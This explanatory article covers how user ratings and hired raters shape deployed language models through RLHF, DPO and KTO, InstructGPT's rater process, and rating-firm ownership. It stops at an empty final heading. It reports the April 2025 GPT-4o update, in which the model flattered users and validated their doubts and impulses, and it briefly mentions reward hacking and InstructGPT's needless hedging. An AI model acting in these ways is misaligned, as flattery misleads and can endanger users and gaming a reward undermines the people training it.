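# How user feedback trains deployed AI models, and who controls it

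## How a user's choice becomes a change in the model

Companies that offer AI chatbots and coding assistants keep adjusting their models after release, partly by using records of what people prefer. A user creates such a record by pressing thumbs-up under an answer, picking the better of two drafts, sending a heart or keeping a suggested line of code. The provider, the company that trains and serves the model, can collect many of these records and train the next version on them. That version then goes to everyone, including people who never rated anything.

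The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment (a token), and therefore to every possible answer. Providers build one in stages. Pretraining on an enormous body of text gives it a general command of language and facts. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers. Preference training follows, using preference labels, each of which records that a person chose one answer over another or rated a single answer good or bad. Labels are practical because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Some labels come from users and others from raters the provider hires.

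Many decisions determine whether and how a user's rating changes a model. The user decides whether to give a rating and often whether to let the provider train on the conversation, and the provider makes nearly all the other decisions.

### What the interface records

A provider's choice of buttons determines which judgements its users can express. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a vote or an emoji reaction. Implicit feedback is a judgement the provider infers from behaviour, such as keeping a code edit or continuing a chat. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta trained the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, lists signals of both kinds. Users could react with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write a comment, and Meta also logged whether they sent another message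 within ten minutes. Papers don't all use these terms the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, calls the heart an implicit signal, although a user has to hold a finger on the message and pick the emoji.

People also judge answers during the conversation itself. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such remarks in a public collection of a million real chats. One of them read 223 conversations closely and found 101 remarks containing feedback, spread across 77 conversations. Users repeated or rephrased a request 37 times, pointed out an error 31 times, asked for clarification 24 times and expressed approval 9 times. A language model then searched the whole collection and found about 174,000 remarks, roughly fifteen negative ones for each positive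 one. This imbalance is unsurprising, since a correction may get the user a better answer and thanks won't. The search was crude, and only 58 of the 134 passages it flagged in the hand-read sample were right. Even so, when the researchers trained three small models on answers that users had approved, a human judge preferred the results to the original models in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. The original models had only been pretrained, so they were a weak baseline.

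*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to turn a user's complaint into a training signal. Suppose a user asks for a YES or NO answer on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and objects. The user only wants a shorter reply, but the method in effect uses the objection as a rating. It computes the probability of each token in the model's answer twice, once with the objection included and once without it. Where the objection lowers a token's probability, training makes the model less likely to use that token when answering the original question.

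### Changes that stay with one user

When a chatbot does better after a correction, the model is usually the same, but its input now includes the correction. Memory features carry this over to later conversations by storing what a user seems to want. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that scores each follow-up message by its wording. "Incorrect" or "redo" counts as −1, "thanks" or "continue" as up to +1, and a message on a new subject counts for less. The score then adjusts a set of numbers stored for that user, which affects the saved preferences the system retrieves next time but doesn't change other people's answers.

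A provider can also change a model's behaviour for everybody without training it, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night after an update to ChatGPT was found to flatter users. On Monday, the company began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. Training is slower and alters the numerical weights inside the shared model.

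### What reaches the training set

The user's consent setting first determines whether a conversation can be used, and the provider chooses the default. This still leaves far too many conversations to use. Nie and colleagues report that Meta first removed material on privacy and safety grounds, then pruned near-duplicates, and then applied quotas. Opening turns had to make up at least 10% of the sample, and no single character could supply more than 3% of the conversations. When the cap limits the most popular character, a fan of that character has a smaller chance of shaping the model than a fan of an obscure one.

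Sampling can also change how much weight users' judgements carry. Only about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart, but Han and colleagues raised the share of such messages to 10% of their training data.

Even when a conversation passes the filters, the user's own judgment may not be used. Meta sent some of these conversations to hired annotators, who ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were, answered set questions about quality and rewrote poor replies. In these cases the annotators, not the users, chose between replies. Meta's engineers also filtered the pairs of replies by differences in length and number of emojis, to keep those features from counting as quality in the next stage.

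### From choices to scores

No company could pay people to read every answer a model produces during training. It trains a reward model on the preference data instead, a second model that scores answers in place of a person. Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, slightly simplified, it reads:

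$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, meaning the user's request and any conversation before it. $A$ and $B$ are two answers, $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the probability that a person prefers $A$, and $r(x,A)$ is the score of $A$. The constant $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding five points to both leaves it unchanged.

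Take 100 people who compare $A$ and $B$, and let 73 of them prefer $A$. The gap that reproduces this split is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(73/27)$, or about 0.99. Training finds it by adjusting the scores until the average of the following quantity, the loss, is as small as possible:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In each label, $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. At a gap of 0.99, each of the 73 labels for $A$ contributes 0.31 to the loss and each of the 27 labels for $B$ contributes 1.31. Widening the gap further would raise the total loss on the 27 labels by more than it lowered the total loss on the 73. If one more person chooses $B$, the gap shrinks from 0.99 to 0.96.

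Real datasets rarely contain a hundred votes on the same pair of answers. The reward model estimates scores for all answers from labels spread across many pairs, so a vote on one answer also changes the scores of similar answers. The provider decides how large the reward model is, which labels it is trained on and when its training stops.

The scores miss some of what people care about, because a strong preference and a mild one can produce the same label. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that when users differ, comparisons alone don't contain enough information to find the model with the highest average benefit, even if every individual chooses exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. When there are three or more answers, pooling people's preferences can also rank the majority's favourite below another answer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example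 in which five people rank colours. Two of them put red first, then green, then blue, and the other three put blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the majority's favourite and beats red three to two. But a standard reward model ranks answers by their total pairwise wins, as a Borda count does in an election. Red has 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so the model ranks red first.

### How 73% becomes nearly 100%

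Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts the reward model to work. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In this role researchers call the language model the policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Rafailov and colleagues state the objective as:

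$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average score ($\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average) over prompts $x$ from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ and the answers $y$ that the policy $\pi$ gives to them. The second is the KL penalty, which compares the policy with the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model with which training began. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities diverge. The provider sets $\beta$, a positive number that controls how strongly the penalty discourages moving away from the reference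 model.

There are two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on answers roughly like those it trained on, and a policy that moves far enough from them will find bad answers that score well, which is one form of reward hacking. Second, the penalty keeps some variety in the answers. Without it, the best policy always gives the single top-scoring answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that if preferences split 51 to 49 between two answers, the policy would then never give the less preferred one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the same result as a theorem.

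With the penalty in place, the best possible policy has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. For two answers, the formula means that the odds of $A$ against $B$ after training equal the odds before training times $(73/27)^{1/\beta}$. If the odds start even, a $\beta$ of 1 makes the policy give $A$ 73% of the time, matching the share of voters who preferred it. A $\beta$ of 0.5 squares the voters' odds, which raises $A$ to about 88%. A $\beta$ of 0.1 raises them to the tenth power, so the policy gives $A$ more than 99.9% of the time. It then gives $B$, which 27% of voters preferred, about once in 21,000 replies.

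| Share of people who prefer A | A's share of answers, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 73% | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |

The last column is the realistic one. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.01, even an option with 51% of the votes would make up 98% of the replies. The effect of a single vote depends on how close the count is. With the count at 73 to 27 and $\beta$ at 0.1, one more vote for $B$ raises its share from one reply in 21,000 to one in about 14,500, which nobody would notice. When the count is nearly even, a few votes can reverse what almost every user sees.

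The result also depends on the starting model. Suppose it gave $A$ only 10% of the time. Training on the same 73 votes raises that to just 23% with $\beta$ at 1, but to over 99.9% with $\beta$ at 0.1. Lowering $\beta$ weakens the penalty, so the model keeps less of its old preference and gives the majority's answer almost every time. Xiao and colleagues show that the trained model reproduces the split among people only if $\beta$ equals 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. The second condition almost never holds. When they drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, an open model, its relative preference for one answer over the other was very often close to 0 or 100%, possibly because longer texts have far lower probabilities than short ones.

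This describes the optimum, and actual training stops short of it. The value of $\beta$ also means little by itself, since doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that whether the optimum is narrower than the range of answers people would give depends on the scores, the starting model and the human answers used for comparison. But narrowing does occur in practice. When Slocum and colleagues trained a small open model on preference pairs and repeatedly asked it for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, it kept giving the doctor the same name.

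For some questions, amplifying the majority preference is plainly not a fault. Rafailov and colleagues observe that if half the population believes a misconception, nobody wants a model that asserts it half the time. Some disagreement is also noise. Raters disagree 37% of the time in one widely used dataset, and where the cause is carelessness, siding with the majority corrects for it. This argument is much weaker for a question such as how best to reduce income inequality, where Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey that splits 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% among four policies. The formula does not distinguish errors from minority views, so it amplifies the majority preference in both cases.

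Providers could weaken this effect with a larger $\beta$, but that also limits improvement. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested several values on a very small model, trained on tasks with checkable answers rather than on preferences. On one task, the strongest penalty, 0.3, preserved nearly all the original variety without reducing accuracy. On another, the model with that penalty solved 21% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% for a method that trained again on solutions already found. Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two, with one weight for variety and another for closeness to the starting model. In theory, a variety weight of 1 restores proportional shares, apart from the starting model's own bias. In their experiments, quality dropped before the weight reached 1, and an intermediate setting worked best. Whichever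 method a provider picks, how far the majority prevails is an engineering setting that the voters do not choose.

### Training without a reward model

RLHF is laborious, because the model has to keep generating answers for the reward model to score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same optimum with less machinery. They took the formula for the best policy and solved it for the score:

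$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward quantity $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute from the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

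$\mathcal{D}$ is now the set of labelled comparisons, each with a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The policy is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$. The score it implies for an answer, leaving out the term that cancelled, is $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The other symbols keep their meaning. Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the change is larger when the policy scores the rejected answer above the chosen one. The optimum is the same as RLHF's, so the earlier arithmetic with 73 and 27 still applies.

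DPO still needs pairs, and a thumbs-up comes alone. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, devised a method for single ratings, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

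$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the rating is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if the rating is bad} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ contains individually rated answers. The log ratio $r_\theta(x,y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The reference point $z_0$ estimates the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which measures how far the policy has moved overall. The value $v$ of a well-rated answer therefore rises only if $r_\theta$ grows more than $z_0$, and that of a badly rated answer only if $r_\theta$ grows less than $z_0$. $\beta$ sets how soon further gains stop counting. $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights for good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable")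 ratings, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies.

In tests on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples, and KTO still did better than DPO did with the full set. This matters for product feedback, where complaints and compliments rarely balance. When there are ten bad ratings for every good one, they recommend counting each good rating 10 to 15 times as heavily as a bad one. The provider therefore also sets how much a thumbs-up counts relative to a thumbs-down.

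DPO and KTO can also treat a minority's preference differently. DPO's optimum can favour the answer that fewer people chose if the starting model gives that answer a high enough probability relative to the other. With 73 votes to 27 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the ratio would have to exceed 21,000 to one, which is possible between whole texts of unequal length. In such a case, a KTO update with equal weights pushes the model towards the majority's answer. KTO also nearly ignores examples very far from what the policy currently does. Many of those will be mislabelled, but some may be the hard cases from which the model had most to learn.

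### Weighing the ratings and deciding on release

Developers almost never train a model on user ratings alone. OpenAI says its reward signals consider whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. It says the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Han and colleagues report that at Meta, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every run, while the model that predicted hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

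Meta used user feedback less directly to train its AI characters. Its main reward model learned from annotators' rankings, and Nie and colleagues used only two predictions of user behaviour, whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the chat, to help select examples for fine-tuning. A model wrote several replies to each prompt, and the highest-scoring reply was added to the training set if it passed a threshold. Nie and colleagues judged user signals unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. People tend not to give a thumbs-up when the model asks a sensible clarifying question, but to give one to the concrete answer that follows, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups scores long answers higher than questions.

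Ratings also become outdated. Meta's reward model of September 2024 picked the preferred reply in 72.5% of comparisons from that month's batch of static conversations, but in only 57.2% of those from the October batch, which it had not seen. This is one reason developers value on-policy data (feedback on answers from the same version of the model that they are training), which they have to keep collecting as the model changes.

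Companies use user feedback again when they test a new version before it replaces the old one. OpenAI runs automated evaluations, has staff try the model by hand and checks its safety. It then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of randomly chosen users while the rest keep the old one, and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. Meta typically gave 10% of traffic to the new character model and 10% to the current one for a week, and measured how many people engaged and how much. A reward model can also stand in for users at this stage. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the average predicted rate of heart reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in actual heart reactions. Han and colleagues suggest using this prediction, alongside other checks, to stop a release that users would like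 less.

The provider decides how to interpret the evidence from the test group. Before OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company launched it.

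## InstructGPT: users supplied the prompts, hired raters the choices

Pretraining alone teaches a language model to continue text, which is different from doing what someone asks. OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, the company's large 2020 model, for a short story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. It produced three more requests for stories. InstructGPT, which has the same architecture but was trained further, wrote the story.

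*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to get from one model to the other. Researchers had already tried the method on simulated robots, Atari games and text summaries. OpenAI applied it to the full range of its customers' requests, then served the resulting models to those customers. The customers wrote most of the prompts for the preference training, but about forty contractors paid by OpenAI judged the answers.

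### Prompts from the Playground

Customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so OpenAI first had its raters write some. The raters wrote arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and prompts based on uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on the raters' own answers and offered it on the Playground, a web page where customers could try models by hand. OpenAI then collected the prompts customers typed there, and a recurring notice warned them that it could train on their data. It did not use requests from customers' finished products.

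It also removed near-duplicates, filtered the training prompts for personal information and accepted at most 200 prompts from any one user ID. The prompts for reinforcement learning averaged six per customer, which implies roughly 5,200 customers. The limit was loose, since a customer who reached it could supply more than thirty times the average.

| Training stage | Prompts from raters | Prompts from customers | Source of the answer or judgement |
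|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | Raters wrote example answers |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | Raters ranked the model's answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | The reward model scored answers |

Customers therefore decided much of what the model was trained on. About 57% of the prompts for the reward model asked for writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% asked for classification or answers to questions. Public collections of language tasks lean towards classification and question answering, because a computer can mark those tasks automatically. OpenAI trained two comparison models on such collections, and its raters preferred InstructGPT in 78% of comparisons with one and 79% with the other. Part of that gap comes from preference training, which the comparison models lacked, but raters also preferred a version of InstructGPT without preference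 training in about 70% of comparisons.

### Forty raters and their instructions

OpenAI found its raters through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies data labellers. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and graded the replies. They also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech for, since OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgements and a grade of 6 out of 7, so a careful candidate with different standards would have struggled to get in. They made the final selection subjectively.

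Nineteen raters answered an anonymous survey about themselves. The largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, followed by American. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

For each prompt, a rater saw between four and nine answers, scored each from 1 to 7, noted problems such as invented facts or violent content, and ranked the answers from best to worst. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs and dropped ties, so four answers produced up to six preference labels and nine produced up to 36. The company averaged the loss over all the pairs from one prompt, so a long ranking counted no more than a short one. To save money, it assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each.

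OpenAI wrote the raters' instructions, revised them during the project and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. While collecting training data, it told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed that order for the final tests because it cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness. As the first rule would suggest, the trained model usually did what users asked, even when that could cause harm. When researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

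A less prominent instruction from OpenAI, that raters reward humility about what one can know, may have made InstructGPT hedge too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that too many factors were involved to predict the result, even though the pumpkin would very probably explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction led raters to reward hedging and that the reward model learned this preference. They did not isolate the effect, and they call for more study of how instructions affect the labels and, through them, the model.

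### How often the raters agreed

The screened raters agreed with one another on which answer was better 72.6% of the time, close to the 73% among researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries. If every comparison had been equally contested, that rate would mean that about 84% of raters favoured one answer and 16% the other. But some comparisons must have been nearly unanimous and others close to evenly split. OpenAI collected only one judgement for most comparisons, so it could not tell which ones were contested.

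Training then amplified the raters' majority preferences. OpenAI set $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty, at 0.02. If two answers start out equally likely and 55% of raters prefer one of them, that answer becomes more than 20,000 times as likely as the other under the optimal policy. Training does not reach this optimum, and OpenAI also mixed in ordinary pretraining text to preserve the model's older skills. Still, a narrow preference among a few dozen people could become the normal behaviour of a model that thousands of customers used.

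OpenAI tested whether the model had merely learned its own raters' tastes by hiring a separate group from the same suppliers, who took no screening test and produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. They also agreed with one another slightly more often than the original raters, 77.3% of the time, so that level of consistency apparently didn't require screening. In another test, OpenAI split the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%, so most of what they learned was common to the raters. Neither test included customers as judges, so neither showed whether customers had the same preferences.

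### The result against GPT-3

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), to a GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples of how to follow instructions, the figure fell to 71%. Raters even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

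InstructGPT also improved on GPT-3 on some other measures. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful ones, but no fewer without such a request. It was also no less biased on two standard tests.

The test prompts came from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. Hired raters again judged the responses, and they had only the prompt to help them guess what each customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the raters could guess wrong. The 85% is therefore good evidence that the raters thought InstructGPT served customers better, but only indirect evidence that customers would have agreed.

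### Whose preferences the model reflects

Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. The raters expressed their preferences under instructions from the people who paid them. The researchers count their own preferences as a separate influence because they wrote the instructions and settled the edge cases.

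Customers supplied the prompts, and they were also an unusual group. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which tilted the group towards the company's networks. Customers' interests can also conflict with those of the people who use their products. For instance, a customer might want a model that keeps people on a platform as long as possible, which those people may not want.

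Customers influenced which requests the model learned to handle, about forty contractors chose between the answers, and OpenAI decided what the contractors should count as better. OpenAI's power was the broadest, because one change to its instructions could alter the judgements on every prompt. Customers who disliked the answers could send different prompts but had no way to rate the answers within this procedure.

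Ouyang and colleagues think it is impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences at once, and they do not claim that researchers, raters or customers are the right source of preferences. They suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority group when the text mainly affects that group, or building models that different groups can adapt to their own values.

### What speaks for and against hired raters

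A company can train and test hired raters, answer their questions, tell them to check facts, and pay them to spend time on a difficult comparison. A user who asks a question often doesn't know the answer, and may give a thumbs-up to a confident invention. The drop in made-up information fits this argument, although it comes from tasks where raters could easily check the output against a source text. OpenAI generally told raters to skip tasks that required knowledge they lacked.

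Rating firms have since recruited people with that knowledge. By 2025, Scale AI earned most of its revenue by giving AI developers access to specialists, from historians to scientists, some with doctorates, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). A single annotation could cost as much as $100. For a medical question or a long piece of code, one specialist's judgement may well be more useful than many clicks from people who cannot tell whether the answer is right.

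The case for hired raters is weaker where there is no fact to check. Whether a joke is funny or a reply too blunt depends on who is asking and why, and a rater sees only the prompt. Researchers at Meta have since argued that users are the better judges of chatbot replies. The group of forty raters was also too small to represent the people a model serves, and it was mostly young and English-speaking. Later projects have recruited far more broadly, but hired raters still apply the client's rules, so their agreement can come from those rules as well as from the quality of the answers.

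### Political instructions at xAI and Apple

The same power extends to politics. xAI, which Elon Musk founded to build the chatbot Grok, calls its raters "AI tutors", and Business Insider reported on the instructions it gave them. Snoswell writes in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* that xAI told the tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It also told them that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and should not treat both sides of a debate as having merit when they do not. Under these rules, the tutor decides case by case whether a side has merit, with xAI's examples of bias in mind.

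It is hard to establish how far the rules changed Grok, because xAI also steers it through the system prompt. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions and recreated earlier versions by restoring old system prompts, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July 2025, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the newspaper's account, quoted by FlowingData (2025).

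These shifts came from changes to the system prompt, so they are weak evidence of the tutors' influence. A business version of Grok that runs without those prompts offers a more useful comparison. The Decoder reports that its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. If it had the same training as the public version, the tutors' instructions had not pushed it far to the right on these questions. They may still have had a smaller effect, but measuring it would require two models trained on labels collected under different instructions. Training may also have affected other behaviour. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, names it among the likely causes of Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025.

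Politico obtained the 2024 and March 2025 versions of the guidelines for the roughly 200 people in Barcelona who evaluate Apple's AI for a subcontractor, TransPerfect. According to MobileSyrup's (2025) summary of the report, the later version called for more care with diversity programmes, elections and vaccines, all subjects on which President Trump had campaigned or acted. Apple and TransPerfect both denied a change in policy, though AppleInsider notes that they did not deny updating the guidelines regularly.

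Frequent revision is normal. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) describes a rulebook of about 170 pages. Apple issued two versions of it seven weeks apart in the autumn of 2024, so a new edition in March 2025 is not by itself a sign of political pressure. The choice of subjects is stronger evidence of it. Comparing the rulebooks cannot show whether Apple's models then answered differently.

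### Who owns the rating firms

Several competing developers may use the same supplier of raters. Scale AI, which found some of the raters for InstructGPT, worked for Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Meta. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion. The shares carried no votes, but Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to work on what the company calls superintelligence, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Wang also kept a seat on Scale's board. By December 2026 he was both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026).

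Meta's rivals reacted within days. Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year but now prepared to leave. Reuters also reported that Microsoft was pulling back and xAI was looking to leave. *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would keep Scale as one of many suppliers. Less than a week later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI was phasing Scale out, that it had begun doing so before the deal, and that Scale met only a small fraction of its needs.

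The customers were worried about secrecy. A developer that orders ratings often sends the rating firm its own data and unreleased prototypes, and the firm can tell from the tasks what the developer is trying to improve. Scale said it was committed to protecting customer data. The customers were not reported to fear that Meta would tamper with other companies' ratings. A client that writes its own guidelines and checks the labels would have some defence against tampering.

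It is unclear how complete the departures were. Sina Finance lists the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US Department of Defense among Scale's customers in December 2026. But Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, still counts OpenAI and Google among the laboratories served by the unit that cut jobs. Scale says it is still investing in that business.

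The raters have much less freedom than the clients. *Zuckerbergs gullgutt overvåker europeiske IT-arbeidere* (Bech-Nielsen, 2026) describes a report that Scale closely monitors its highly educated data workers. The nineteen InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey were fairly content; seventeen agreed that the pay was fair and none disagreed. But they belonged to a small team in daily contact with the researchers, so their experience is weak evidence about work at a large supplier.

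Some developers avoid the risk of a shared supplier by doing the rating in-house. Brendan Foody, who runs the rating firm Mercor, told Reuters that many laboratories wanted to hire their own raters to keep their data secure. Meta has gone further and assigned its own engineers to label data. This contributed to what *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) calls an open revolt in a unit of 6,500 people.

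xAI already had about 1,500 raters of its own in 2025, its largest team. On the evening of 12 September it dismissed at least 500 of them by email, as Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* relates, and moved from generalists towards specialists in fields such as medicine and finance. A third of the people whose judgements trained Grok had lost that role overnight.

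## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

For InstructGPT, OpenAI paid contractors to judge answers to other people's requests. Three years later, it updated GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users, and one of several changes was a reward signal based on ratings from the users themselves. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one of them asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. This example comes from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost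 Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. More worryingly, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI.

By Sunday OpenAI had decided to act. It first changed the system prompt as a stopgap, then on Monday 28 April began restoring the previous version from late March, which staff called GG.

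GG, the version OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. Those cases can't be attributed to the April update, which was live for only a few days, but they show why returning to GG was not a full remedy.

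### OpenAI's explanation

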